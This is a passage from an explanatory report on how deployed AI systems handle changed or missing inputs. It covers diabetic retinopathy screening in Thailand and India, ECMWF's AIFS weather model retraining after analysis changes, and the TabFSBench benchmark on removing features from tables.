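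For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics. They found that the system's quality threshold did not suit the photographs that clinics with few resources could produce. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020), nurses screened dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images.

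Pupils narrow in a bright room, so less of the camera's flash reaches the retina and part of the photograph may be dark. Waiting for the pupil to widen and repeating a blurred photograph both take time. This is a measurement shift because the same eye would have given a usable photograph in a darker, less busy clinic.

At first, any patient whose photograph was rejected was automatically referred to a specialist at another clinic on another day. This was hard for people who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Nurses were frustrated when the system rejected a photograph in which they could see no sign of disease. Some spent time retaking or editing photographs. Editing is risky because an altered photograph might pass the quality check and still differ from those the disease network was trained on.

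Slow internet connections added to the delays. Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* reports that each image took 60 to 90 seconds to upload. One nurse said the clinic had screened only ten patients in its first two hours.

*Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) describes how the researchers changed the procedure during the study. Specialists began to review rejected photographs alongside the patients' medical records, and referred only the patients who needed it. This moved work from patients to specialists without changing the model.

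This avoided journeys that could be long. According to *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019), most people with diabetes in Thailand live 100 km or more from the provincial hospitals where ophthalmologists usually work.

### Accuracy in the Thai trial

The system was accurate on the patients it could assess. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial that ran at nine primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020 and analysed 7,651 patients. Regional retina specialists also read every image as a safety measure, and a separate group of specialists decided the correct grade.

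| Vision-threatening retinopathy | Google's system | Regional specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 91.4% | 84.8% |
| Specificity | 95.4% | 95.5% |
| Positive predictive value | 79.2% | 75.6% |

The system found more of the serious disease than the specialists did, with nearly the same specificity. In the trial, 2,412 patients (31.5%) were referred, including people with ungradable images or poor eyesight as well as those with retinopathy or oedema. The trial also excluded people whose eyes staff could not photograph at all. A clinic can therefore learn little from the accuracy figures about how many patients it would have to send elsewhere.

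### More than 600,000 patients in India

The system, now called ARDA, has been used most in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, where it has screened more than 600,000 people. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) evaluates it on a random sample of photographs, one from each of 4,537 patients at 45 sites. The sample was drawn about once a quarter between January 2019 and July 2023. Three US ophthalmologists graded every photograph, and the researchers kept only those on which all three reached a consensus. Several of the researchers worked for Google or its sister company Verily.

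| Photographs | ARDA | Human graders |
|---|---|---|
| Ungradable for retinopathy | 947 (20.9%) | 596 (13.1%) |
| Moderate or worse retinopathy | 674 | 557 |
| Severe or proliferative retinopathy | 257 | 146 |

On gradable photographs, ARDA had a sensitivity of 97.0% and a specificity of 96.4% for severe or proliferative retinopathy. It graded four such cases as moderate, but moderate disease also leads to a referral, so Brant and colleagues reported a rate of zero for clinically important misses.

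The zero miss rate also depends on what happens to rejected photographs. Four errors and a sensitivity of 97.0% imply about 133 severe cases in the calculation, whereas the human graders found 146. The other dozen or so were presumably in photographs that ARDA had rejected. Those patients did not count as missed, because the programme refers anyone with an ungradable photograph of either eye. If it had told them to come back next year instead, the miss rate would not have been zero.

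This policy leads to many referrals. ARDA rejected 947 photographs and found moderate or worse retinopathy in 674, so poor photographs were a more common reason for referral than retinopathy. The rejection rate was 32.5% for people over 60 and 14.9% for those 60 or younger.

These rates are for photographs, not patients. The rate for patients could be lower, because staff took up to three photographs of each eye and used drops to widen the pupils if all of them failed, so a better photograph may have followed a rejected one. But it could also be higher, because each patient has two eyes and one bad photograph is enough for a referral.

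Brant and colleagues estimate that the programme has referred at least 22,200 people with severe or proliferative disease since 2019. They multiplied the 600,000 patients by 3.7%, the rate of such disease in gradable photographs. The estimate assumes that the disease is equally common among people with ungradable photographs, and it counts referrals rather than people who reached a specialist.

Some errors also got past the strict quality check. About 15 of the 398 patients with sight-threatening disease received no referral. All of them had macular oedema that ARDA had missed.

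Google and a licensing partner plan to use the system to screen about a million people in Thailand over ten years, according to Nation Thailand's *Google, Perceptra offer AI-powered diabetic retinopathy screening* (2025).

### Two ways to count a refusal

In a hypothetical screening programme, 100 of 1,000 people have disease that needs a referral. The product rejects the photographs of 200 people, 20 of whom have the disease. Among the 800 people whose photographs it accepts, it flags 76 of the 80 with the disease and 36 of the 720 without it.

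| Invented example | Rejected patients excluded | Rejected patients counted as referrals |
|---|---|---|
| People in the calculation | 800 | 1,000 |
| Sensitivity | 76 of 80 (95%) | 96 of 100 (96%) |
| Specificity | 684 of 720 (95%) | 684 of 900 (76%) |
| People referred | 112 | 312 |
| Positive predictive value | 68% | 31% |

The figures in the first column would look excellent in marketing material, although one person in five went home without a result. The specialist clinic's workload, shown in the second column, is almost three times as high, and most of the extra visitors have no disease that needs treatment.

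Neither column shows how many people get a diagnosis. Suppose everyone with a positive result sees a specialist, but only half of the rejected patients do. The programme then finds 76 + 10 = 86 of the 100 cases. If none of the rejected patients see a specialist, it finds 76.

Each method can also make a product look better than it is. When researchers exclude rejected patients, a supplier can improve the reported accuracy by having its product reject the most difficult photographs. When they count rejections as referrals, a product that rejected every patient would have a sensitivity of 100%, though its specificity would be zero. A buyer therefore needs the rejection rate as well as the sensitivity and specificity, preferably from clinics like its own.

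Published studies often use the first method. *Artificial intelligence for diabetic retinopathy in low-income and middle-income countries*, a 2023 review, found that most studies left out images that human graders had called ungradable. *Prospective evaluation of an artificial intelligence-enabled algorithm for automated diabetic retinopathy screening* (Heydon, Egan and colleagues, 2021) used the second method. It tested one product on 30,000 patients in England's screening programme and grouped technical failures with positive results.

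### Comparisons of commercial products

Rejection rates differ greatly between products, even on identical photographs. *Comparison of 21 artificial intelligence algorithms in automated diabetic retinopathy screening* (Kubin, Huhtinen and colleagues, 2024) tested 21 products on the same photographs of 156 Finnish patients. Staff took the photographs with a handheld camera, and one of the researchers worked for the camera's manufacturer. The suppliers took part on condition that the results would not identify their products, so letters replace the names.

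| Product | Patients it could not grade |
|---|---|
| E | 28.2% |
| G | 10.9% |
| A | 1.9% |
| L | 1.9% |
| J | 0.6% |
| The other 16 products | 0% |

Product E rejected more than a quarter of the patients, which seems excessive because the human graders judged the photographs to be of good quality. Four of the five most accurate products rejected no patients, and the fifth was product A. But a low rejection rate did not guarantee accuracy. Across all 21 products, sensitivity ranged from 13.3% to 96.7% and specificity from 20% to 100%.

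A product can also accept photographs that it should refuse. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025) tested an AI system on 686 eyes at a community health centre in Moga, in northern India. Human graders could not grade 50 of the eyes, 21 of which had a cataract, a clouding of the lens that hides the retina. The AI refused only four of those 50 and graded the other 46, including all 21 with cataracts. The results staff received for those 46 did not indicate that a specialist would have been unable to see the retina properly.

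The largest comparison is *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, 2025), which tested eight commercial products on 202,886 screening visits in north-east London. The researchers invited 25 suppliers, including Google and Verily, whose system did not take part. Depending on the product, sensitivity for disease that needed a referral ranged from 83.7% to 98.7%, and between 4.3% and 61.4% of people with no retinopathy had a positive result.

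A positive result in this study could mean signs of disease, an unreadable image or a technical failure, so a high false-positive rate does not by itself show that a product misreads healthy eyes. The product may instead be rejecting many images of them. Either way, the screening service needs a human grader to look at the images. That takes a few minutes and requires nothing of the patient, whereas patients in the Thai clinics originally had to travel if their image was rejected.

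### Who pays for a refusal, and who pays for a mistake

When a product rejects too many photographs, patients lose time and wages, and specialists see many people who don't need them. Rejecting too few may give a smaller number of patients a false all-clear. Brant and colleagues note that half of untreated eyes with severe proliferative disease go blind within five years. The supplier chooses the default quality threshold but bears neither the travel costs nor the harm from lost sight. A strict threshold also improves the product's accuracy figures whenever researchers leave out the rejected photographs. Google set ARDA's threshold to favour accurate grading, and Brant and colleagues write that each institution could in principle have its own setting.

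The right setting depends partly on how often rejected patients turn out to have the disease. *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland* reports that 3,567 people had ungradable images at their first screening. At the next one, 61.6% had no retinopathy, 10.0% had some, and 28.4% had ungradable images again. A US programme for American Indians and Alaska Natives followed up 799 patients with ungradable images. *Prevalence of diabetic retinopathy and diabetic macular edema* reports that 2.6% of them had proliferative disease and 2.9% had macular oedema. It concludes that sight-threatening disease was not substantially more common among them than among other patients.

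Most automatic referrals would therefore be unnecessary, but ignoring patients whose photographs are rejected would miss about as much serious disease as leaving the same number of people unscreened. Having a specialist look at the photograph first, as in Thailand, avoids some of the trips for referral. In the Indian sample, human graders could read at least 351 of the 947 photographs that ARDA rejected. The other patients would still need a new photograph or an eye examination.

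Clinics can also take better photographs. *Predictors of photographic quality with a handheld nonmydriatic fundus camera* followed a photographer in India who was learning to use a handheld camera without pupil-widening drops. The share of gradable photographs, excluding eyes with cataracts or bleeding, rose from 68.4% in the first 55 eyes to 94.6% in the last 55. Across the whole study, drops raised the gradable share from 76.2% to 90.1%, close to the 92.0% from a tabletop camera with drops.

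Practice does not help much when the obstruction is inside the eye. In the same study, advanced cataract cut the odds of a gradable photograph by 92%, and bleeding inside the eye cut them by 76%. These patients need a specialist anyway, so a product that rejects their photographs and refers them for an examination is working correctly.

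## ECMWF's AI weather model: retraining when the inputs change

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) produces both an AI model and the data the model runs on, unlike the suppliers of the sepsis, mammography and eye-screening products, who had little control over the data from hospitals and clinics. ECMWF plans changes to its data months ahead, so it can retrain the model before they take effect. Even so, one change in 2025 led to false forecasts of rain.

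ECMWF's Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) is much like a packaged product, although ECMWF is an intergovernmental organisation rather than a company. It does one job, predicting the weather, and needs a fixed list of inputs, including temperature, humidity and wind at 13 levels of the atmosphere, air pressure at the surface, and soil moisture and temperature. One version, AIFS Single, produces a single forecast, while another, AIFS ENS, produces a set of slightly different forecasts to show how uncertain the outlook is.

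### How ECMWF trains AIFS

Every forecast starts from an analysis, the best available estimate of the world's weather at one moment. Instruments leave large gaps, so ECMWF combines millions of observations with a short forecast from its physics-based model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS). ECMWF's AI model, AIFS, starts from the same analysis, so its inputs are partly the output of another model, much as a mammogram is partly the output of the machine's processing software.

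Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues (2025), in *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*, describe two phases of training:

1. Pre-training uses ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather for which ECMWF ran a single version of the IFS over decades of old observations. The model receives the weather at one moment and six hours earlier, and predicts the weather six hours later. Training adjusts the model to reduce its errors. This phase uses the years 1979 to 2022 and takes 260,000 steps.
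2. Fine-tuning continues the training on the analyses that ECMWF produced for its live forecasts from 2016 to 2022. It takes only about 7,900 steps and makes much smaller adjustments. The model also practises forecasting from its own output, at first six hours ahead and eventually 72.

AIFS uses each six-hour forecast as the input for the next, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps. The model first learns from ERA5, a long and consistent record, and fine-tuning then adapts it to the data it will receive in use. Initial training and fine-tuning together take about three days on a supercomputer.

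### What an upgrade does to the inputs

ECMWF upgrades the IFS in numbered cycles, and each new cycle can change the analysis. The live version since 12 May 2026 is Cycle 50r1. Schloer, Tietsche and colleagues (2026), in *AIFS-SUBS*, list how it differs from ERA5:

| | ERA5 | Live analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Version of the IFS | Cycle 41r2 | Cycle 50r1 |
| Grid spacing | About 31 km | About 9 km |
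| Sea surface temperature and sea ice | Daily values from an outside source | Updated together with the atmosphere |

ECMWF converts the live analysis to AIFS's coarser grid before passing it to the model. The variables, units and format then match the input specification, but the values still differ from those ERA5 would give for the same weather.

A new cycle causes a measurement shift because it changes how ECMWF estimates the weather, not the weather itself. For example, Cycle 50r1 represents snow on sea ice better, which changes the estimated temperature of the air just above the ice. Moldovan and colleagues therefore recommend fine-tuning AIFS regularly on recent analyses.

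### False rain in 2025

AIFS Single became ECMWF's first fully operational AI model in February 2025 and performed very well at first. Then small spots of rain began to appear on its maps, far from any real weather system. ECMWF's *Known AIFS Single forecasting issues* describes forecast rain that built up day after day at the same few points, including one in the Fens in eastern England and another in southern Mongolia, even under clear skies. The excess was usually 1 or 2 mm a day but could reach 25 mm.

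Pinnington (2026), in *Adding Land Variables to the AIFS and introduction to Direct Observation Prediction*, gives two causes. A new IFS cycle had changed the soil moisture values in the analysis, and AIFS had learned a false link between soil moisture and rain. In nature, the main effect is that rain wets the soil. But wet soil and rain often occur together in the training data, so a model can reduce its errors by treating wet soil as a sign of rain. This did little harm until the soil moisture values changed.

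ECMWF made an emergency fix to the soil moisture data in the IFS on 14 May and apologised that July for not telling users sooner (ECMWF, 2025). It also retrained AIFS, giving errors in soil moisture one-hundredth of their previous weight in training. The retrained model, version 1.1, no longer produced the spots. ECMWF (2025) dates its release to 31 July, eleven weeks after the emergency fix, but a later paper on the model gives 27 August.

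The retrained model was about as accurate overall as the old one. A false 2 mm of rain at a few points barely affects a global average, so the usual accuracy scores would have been a poor way to find this fault. The fault was much easier to see on a map of accumulated rain.

### Preparing for Cycle 50r1

ECMWF announced Cycle 50r1 in September 2025, eight months before its release. The upgrade introduced new ocean and sea-ice models and made more use of temperature readings taken 2 metres above the ground. In tests, the existing AIFS performed worse with the upgrade. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that errors in 2-metre temperature grew by up to 20% when AIFS started from the new analysis.

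To retrain the model, ECMWF needed examples of an analysis that was not yet in use. It ran early versions of the new cycle on past observations, which gave about five months of data, covering mid-May to September and December 2024. *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* (Chantry, Clare and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of using these data. The first added a final round of fine-tuning on the new data alone. With some settings the model overfitted, learning quirks of those five months, and with others it learned too little about the new analysis. The second mixed the new data with the older live analyses during fine-tuning. This worked better and became the basis of AIFS version 2.

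Whether version 2 repaired the damage depends on the comparison:

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Version 2 and version 1.1, both started from the new analysis | Version 2 is clearly better |
| Version 2 on the new analysis, version 1.1 on the old one | Version 2 is mostly better over the first five days, but its errors in Arctic 2-metre temperature are up to 30% larger |

The first comparison shows that retraining helped. The second is closer to what users experienced on the day of the change. However, Chantry and colleagues scored each forecast against the analysis it started from, so the upgrade changed both the model's inputs and the standard for judging its output. The losses were less evident when they compared the forecasts with observations.

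Even so, the Arctic problem is probably real. Clare and colleagues attribute it to a shortage of winter examples. The new data covered five months, and December was the only winter month among them, so the model could not learn from them how the new analysis treats snow-covered ice in February.

ECMWF had to release the new AIFS and the new IFS together. It explains that AIFS ENS also did worse on data from the new cycle, so both AI models switched to version 2 with the same forecast run on 12 May. Users had been able to test the new data since February. ECMWF also lets others download its models, and anyone who kept running version 1 on the live analysis after 12 May would have had the larger errors that ECMWF found in its tests.

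### Newer data or more data

Two other experiments support retraining on recent data, but neither shows exactly why it works. In the first, *Hybrid weather prediction using spectral nudging toward machine-learning forecasts* (2026), Polichtchouk, Clare and colleagues built a special version of AIFS and used it to steer the large-scale winds and temperatures in the IFS. They fine-tuned one copy on analyses from 2016 to 2020 and another on those from 2016 to 2023, then tested both on forecasts from June 2024 to February 2026. The extra years improved forecast skill by up to 10%, with the largest gains in the tropics and the Southern Hemisphere.

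The second copy had newer data, but it also had eight years of it instead of five. Polichtchouk and colleagues write that they cannot separate the effect of newer data from the effect of more data. A fairer test would fine-tune each copy on four years of data, one on 2016 to 2019 and the other on 2020 to 2023.

The other experiment has the same limitation. In *AIFS Single 1.1.0*, Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues (2026) retrained their new model without the more recent ERA5 years and with live analyses from only 2019 and 2020. The retrained model did about as well as the previous version of AIFS on one of the main measures of upper-atmosphere skill, so most of the improvement on that measure came from the additional data, some of which was newer and some older.

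ECMWF can fine-tune on all the data it has, so it gains from both effects without knowing how large each one is. Knowing this matters more to a supplier with a limited budget for collecting data. If the improvement comes from the data being recent, a small sample from the current equipment may help more than a large archive.

### A less accurate start or an unfamiliar one

A change to the analysis can harm a forecast either because the new analysis is less accurate or because it is accurate but unlike the training data. Retraining the forecast model mainly helps with the second problem.

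Gupta, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *HealDA*, use a standard approximation to tell them apart:

error after time t ≈ starting error × e^((λ + δλ)t)

Here λ is the rate at which errors grow in the atmosphere itself, and δλ is the extra growth caused by faults in the model. Weather errors roughly double each day. In an invented example, one forecast starts with an error of 1 unit and reaches 8 units after three days. A second starts with an error of 1.68 units and reaches 8 units after two and a quarter days, 18 hours sooner. This gap stays at 18 hours because both errors grow at the same rate. If the model handled the new input badly and the second forecast's errors doubled every 20 hours instead, the gap would widen from 18 hours at the start to 22 hours after one doubling and 30 hours after three.

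HealDA is a neural network that produces an analysis directly from observations, without a physics-based model. It takes under a second, but its analysis is less accurate than ERA5. Gupta and colleagues started three existing AI forecasting models from HealDA's analyses, without retraining them, and compared the forecasts with those started from ERA5.

| Forecasting model | Skill lost with HealDA's analysis |
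|---|---|
| FourCastNet3 | Up to 12 to 18 hours |
| Aurora | About 12 hours |
| FengWu | About 18 to 24 hours |

A loss of 18 hours means that a five-day forecast is only as good as the ERA5-based forecast for five days and 18 hours ahead. The gaps stayed roughly constant, and a closer study of FourCastNet3 showed that its errors grew no faster than before. The loss therefore came mainly from less accurate starting conditions, and the best remedy would be a better analysis. However, HealDA was trained to imitate ERA5, so its output may resemble the models' training data more than the output of a new IFS cycle does.

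Cycle 50r1 appears to be the opposite case, because ECMWF designed it to represent the ocean, ice and snow more realistically, but the old AIFS did worse with it and improved after retraining. A supplier can't assume that better input data will improve the predictions of a model trained on the old data.

### A rainfall model that got worse

Fine-tuning on live data can also backfire. In *CSU-PCAST*, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a rainfall model on ERA5 and satellite-based estimates of rain. In use, the model starts from the analysis of the Global Forecast System (GFS), the main US weather model. They tried to adapt it to these live inputs by fine-tuning it on GFS analyses, with very small adjustments.

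The result was slightly worse on the critical success index, which divides the correct forecasts of rain above some amount by the total of correct forecasts, misses and false alarms. Scores hardly changed for light rain but fell more noticeably for heavy rain, above 10 to 20 mm in six hours. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the model may have picked up errors in the GFS analysis or lost some of what it had learned from ERA5 about large weather patterns. They left this step out of the final model.

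This was a single attempt with one procedure. ECMWF's first attempt at using the new data also failed, and mixing old and new data might have helped here too. But the result is a good reason to keep the old model until the retrained one has performed better, especially on rare events such as heavy rain.

### Why ECMWF also built a model on ERA5 alone

Fine-tuning ties a model to one source of data. Schloer and colleagues trained AIFS-SUBS, which forecasts two to six weeks ahead, on a mixture of ERA5 and live analyses. They also trained a companion model, AIFS-SUBS-ERA5, on ERA5 alone. They wanted its accuracy not to depend on changes to the live system, and they wanted to show how well a model trained this way could forecast.

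The team entered the companion model in the AI Weather Quest, a forecasting competition. Forecasts this far ahead are most useful when they show whether a week will be warmer or wetter than usual, so the team also had to run the model for the same time of year in each of the previous 20 years for comparison. ERA5 uses one version of the IFS for all those years, whereas the live analyses come from many versions.

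When the team started both models from ERA5, AIFS-SUBS scored slightly below its companion over 29 weeks. Schloer and colleagues attribute this to the difference between ERA5 and the data used to fine-tune AIFS-SUBS. The result shows that adapting a model to one data source can make it perform worse with another. A hospital that tunes a product to its own records could have the same problem if it later shares the product with a neighbouring hospital.

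### Outcomes within days

ECMWF can measure the effect of an input change unusually quickly, because anyone can check a five-day forecast five days later. Breast-screening services, by comparison, can wait up to three years to learn which cancers a product missed. ECMWF's *AIFS Single v2 (from 50r1) vs AIFS Single v1.1 (from 50r1)* compares the two versions on forecasts up to ten days ahead, from 180 starting times between 1 January and 31 March 2026. The last outcomes were known by 10 April, a month before the release.

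A weather forecast also does not affect the outcome it is checked against, whereas a sepsis alert can affect which cases count as sepsis. If AIFS fails, forecasters still have the IFS, which ECMWF runs alongside it around the clock.

Some errors still take months to find or repair because they occur only in certain seasons. To correct the Arctic temperatures, ECMWF needed winter data from the new cycle, which summer testing could not supply. Chantry and colleagues plan to train version 3 with more months of Cycle 50r1 data, covering more of the year.

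## TabFSBench: what happens when columns are removed from a table

ECMWF had months to prepare for its changed inputs, but when a laboratory analyser breaks or a data supplier drops a field, a feature disappears without notice, and the product has to run without it or stop. TabFSBench, a 2025 benchmark by Cheng and colleagues, measures how much accuracy models lose when features are missing. The team trained each model on a complete table, removed features from the test data and compared the results. Because nothing else changed, the missing features must have caused any loss. Few of the hospital studies could isolate a cause in this way.

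### Twelve tables and 24 models

The benchmark uses 12 public datasets, each a table with one row per case and one column per feature. In four datasets, the model predicts one of two outcomes, such as good or bad credit risk. In another four, it predicts one of three or four outcomes, such as a penguin's species. In the remaining four, it predicts a number, such as a laptop's price. The tables have between 150 and 83,733 rows.

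Three of the 24 models (LightGBM, XGBoost and CatBoost) use gradient-boosted trees, as does version 2 of Epic's sepsis model. Another 18 are neural networks. The last three are language models, which receive each row as text. Llama 3 8B is a general-purpose model from Meta, while TabLLM and UniPredict are adapted to tables.

Cheng and colleagues removed features one at a time in three orders: most important first, least important first, and random. They measured importance by how strongly a feature correlates with the outcome, on a scale where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. For the random order, they averaged the results over up to 10,000 combinations for each number of missing features.

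### What to put in the gap

For its main results, TabFSBench filled in removed columns with averages or most common values from the training data. It also tested random values and each model's own way of handling missing values. XGBoost and LightGBM send a row with a missing value down a default branch of the tree. CatBoost treats the value as the lowest possible one, and most of the neural networks receive a zero.

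| Accuracy with half the features missing | Model's own method | Training average | Random value |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 0.733 | 0.747 | 0.702 |
| XGBoost | 0.673 | 0.720 | 0.681 |
| MLP, a basic neural network | 0.639 | 0.803 | 0.585 |
| TabPFN, a neural network pre-trained on artificial tables | 0.741 | 0.803 | 0.698 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.720 | 0.677 | 0.502 |

Filling in a missing column with its training average worked best for four of these five models. The basic neural network gained the most, probably because an average is a more plausible value than zero, which would be absurd for something like blood pressure. Llama 3 did better with no value, since its text input can leave the column out.

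*Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) notes that XGBoost's default branches let it use the fact that a value is missing, without any preparation of the data. But XGBoost learns the direction of each default branch from gaps in the training table, so if a supplier trained the product on complete records, the model had no gaps to learn from.

Cheng and colleagues also tried two tools, CAAFE and OCTree, that use a language model to write rules for estimating a missing feature from the others. The results look too good. With every feature removed, the tools raised CatBoost's accuracy from 0.464 to about 0.83, although no features were left to estimate from. Either the tools had information that a real outage would have removed, or the results table contains a mistake.

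### From Δ to accuracy

The benchmark expresses each loss as a fraction of the model's original performance:

Δ = (metric_i − metric_0) / metric_0

Here metric_0 is the performance with all features and metric_i is the performance with i of them missing. For tasks with a fixed set of outcomes, the metric is usually accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct, so Δ is negative when performance drops. For tasks that predict a number, the metric is the typical size of the error, so Δ is positive when performance drops.

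With 40% of features removed at random, LightGBM's average Δ on the two-outcome tasks was −0.192. That would lower a starting accuracy of 0.85 to 0.85 × (1 − 0.192), or about 0.69. CatBoost's Δ was −0.105, which would lower the same starting accuracy to about 0.76. In 1,000 cases, LightGBM would make about 163 extra mistakes and CatBoost about 89. Cheng and colleagues do not explain why two packages that use the same basic method differ so much.

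| Two-outcome tasks | Rank with all features | Δ with 40% missing | Rank with 40% missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernNCA (neural network) | 1 | −0.271 | 24 |
| CatBoost | 2 | −0.105 | 4 |
| XGBoost | 3 | −0.218 | 23 |
| LightGBM | 5 | −0.192 | 21 |
| SAINT (neural network) | 8 | −0.042 | 1 |
| UniPredict | 15 | −0.038 | 2 |
| NODE (neural network) | 22 | −0.031 | 20 |
| TabTransformer (neural network) | 24 | −0.044 | 22 |

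The best model on complete data became the worst once 40% of the features were removed. Cheng and colleagues report that models that do well with all features generally also do relatively well without some of them, but ModernNCA, XGBoost and LightGBM are large exceptions.

No model ranked first in every test. CatBoost ranked first on tasks with two possible outcomes when 20% of features were missing, and at predicting numbers when up to 60% were missing. UniPredict had the best average rank, 2.9 against CatBoost's 4.8, but it cannot predict numbers, so the two averages cover different tasks. Both averages also include tests with every feature removed, where a model can only guess.

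### Why a small loss can mislead

SAINT and TabTransformer had almost the same Δ, but SAINT ranked first with 40% of features missing and TabTransformer ranked 22nd, because TabTransformer was weak to begin with. On a task with two equally common outcomes, guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5. A model that starts at 0.85 can lose 41% of its accuracy before it does no better than guessing, while one that starts at 0.55 can lose only 9%.

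This is even clearer in tasks that involve predicting numbers. With 40% of features missing, CatBoost's error grew by an average of 64%, the largest increase of any model, yet it still ranked first. TabTransformer's error grew by 0.2%, and it ranked 18th of 20.

Stable accuracy can also hide a model's failure to learn from the features. The credit dataset describes 1,000 bank customers by 20 features. Five of the neural networks, including SAINT, had the same accuracy, 0.695, with all 20 features and with none, so their Δ was zero. A model with no features gives every customer the same answer, so 0.695 is presumably the share of good borrowers in the test data. These networks were probably classifying nearly every customer as a good borrower even with all 20 features.

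SAINT's AUROC on the same data fell from 0.732 to 0.5. With all the features, it ranked customers fairly well, and a lender that set its own threshold could have used its scores. After the features were removed, the scores ranked customers no better than chance, but accuracy was unchanged. Another network, TabNet, even had a Δ of +0.324, because its accuracy rose from only 0.525 to 0.695 after the removal.

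A supplier that quotes only a small Δ therefore gives the buyer very little information. The buyer also needs the accuracy and AUROC from before and after the features were removed.

### Which missing features do the most harm

Losses grew with the total correlation of the removed features. Across the 12 datasets, the correlation between that total and the loss was 0.74. Part of this is unsurprising, because removing more features also raises the total. A fairer comparison removes the same number of features each time, as in these results for CatBoost on the credit data:

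| Features removed | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.775 | 0.799 |
| 7 least correlated with the outcome | 0.793 | 0.810 |
| 7 at random, on average | 0.744 | 0.743 |
| 7 most correlated with the outcome | 0.638 | 0.564 |
| All 20 | 0.723 | 0.500 |

Losing the seven weakest features did no harm and may even have helped slightly, since a model can learn chance patterns from uninformative features. Losing the seven strongest made CatBoost less accurate than it was with no features at all. By then, calling every customer a good borrower would have been right more often than running the model. (The accuracy with no features is 0.723 here and 0.695 for the neural networks, presumably because the team tested them on different customers.)

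A feature's correlation with the outcome is only a rough guide to its importance. In a dataset on Australian electricity prices, removing a feature with a correlation of −0.006 cut LightGBM's accuracy from 0.913 to 0.817 and CatBoost's from 0.953 to 0.840. A feature can matter without a straight-line relationship to the outcome. If prices rose every morning and evening and fell at midday and at night, the time of day would be very informative but could have a correlation near zero. A supplier should therefore remove each feature in turn and measure how much accuracy falls, even for features with correlations near zero.

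### What carries over to commercial products

The general lessons probably apply to commercial products: losses vary widely between models, and a few features can account for most of the loss. The exact figures are much less likely to apply. Six of the 12 tables have fewer than 1,300 rows, whereas Mass General Brigham tuned its sepsis model on about 250,000 encounters. The datasets are also public, so the language models may have seen some of them during training, which would help them guess an outcome from very little information.

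Real outages are rarely random. If an analyser fails, all its results disappear at once. Removing features at random often leaves a related feature that carries some of the same information, so the average performance loss may understate the effect of a real outage. Cheng and colleagues recognise this and have built a more realistic version of their heart disease data. In one step, patients have no electrocardiogram, so both features taken from it are missing. In another, they have not done an exercise test, which removes two more. The main results do not use these grouped removals, so a buyer would still need an outage test on the actual product.

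Missing data can also be informative, which TabFSBench doesn't capture because it removes a feature from every row. In a hospital, a lactate result may be missing because the doctor saw no reason to order the test, which suggests that the patient is less ill. Filling the gap with the average lactate of tested patients would make this patient look sicker than they are.

TabFSBench did not test added features, since models ignore them. But if a laboratory renames a test, the product's input has one feature missing and an unfamiliar one added. The product fills in the missing feature with an average and ignores the new column, even though that column contains the correct result.

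TabFSBench does not count alerts. At Michigan, 4.1% of encounters involved sepsis, so a product that never raised an alert would have an accuracy of 95.9%. Filling in missing strong features with averages tends to pull scores towards the middle, so a product with a high threshold could stop raising alerts with hardly any change in its accuracy.

### Earlier benchmarks that keep the columns

Before TabFSBench, most research on changing tables kept the columns the same and varied the data in them. Two benchmarks from 2023 are typical. Cheng and colleagues report that TableShift compares 19 types of model on 15 two-outcome tasks, and that WhyShift uses five real datasets to study differences between places and periods. For example, a model might be trained in one region and tested in another, with the same features in both. These benchmarks mainly test changes in the population and in the relation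 between features and outcome, so a good result on them is weak evidence that a product can cope with a missing column.

*Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2025) used nine datasets from the two benchmarks to compare XGBoost with TabPFN v2, the second version of the network in the first table above. XGBoost was more accurate under both covariate shift and concept shift, but its lead was larger under concept shift. This makes sense, because TabPFN infers its predictions from old cases, and under concept shift the relationship in those cases no longer holds.

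Large tables have made such comparisons difficult. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tested pre-trained models like TabPFN on only three TableShift datasets and reports that large tables strained the available computing resources. *End-to-End Compression for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) addresses this by compressing the training rows, and its model ran on tables with up to about 6 million of them. The paper still lists missing values and distribution shifts among the things its artificial training data should cover better.

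The newest results come from BeyondArena, a 2026 benchmark that includes tests on later periods and on groups absent from the training data, such as a new hospital. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that the company's latest model ranks first overall, but carefully tuned conventional neural networks did better on new groups, later periods and very large tables. When Prior Labs left out tables with more than 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matched its best rivals on new groups and later periods.

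### Models that accept varying columns

Pre-trained models such as TabPFN seem well suited to missing columns because they are not tied to one table. TabPFN learns a general method of prediction from many artificial tables. It then takes the user's table of past cases with known outcomes and predicts the outcome of a new case without further training. The next table can have entirely different columns.

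Despite this flexibility, TabPFN v2 lost accuracy in the TabFSBench tests when columns present in the past cases were missing from the new ones. With 40% of features missing on two-outcome tasks, its accuracy fell by 0.127 from 0.852. TabFSBench appears to mix relative losses with plain differences in this comparison, so the exact drop is uncertain. On either reading, TabPFN v2 lost more than CatBoost and less than XGBoost. On tasks that involved predicting numbers, its error grew far less than that of either package.

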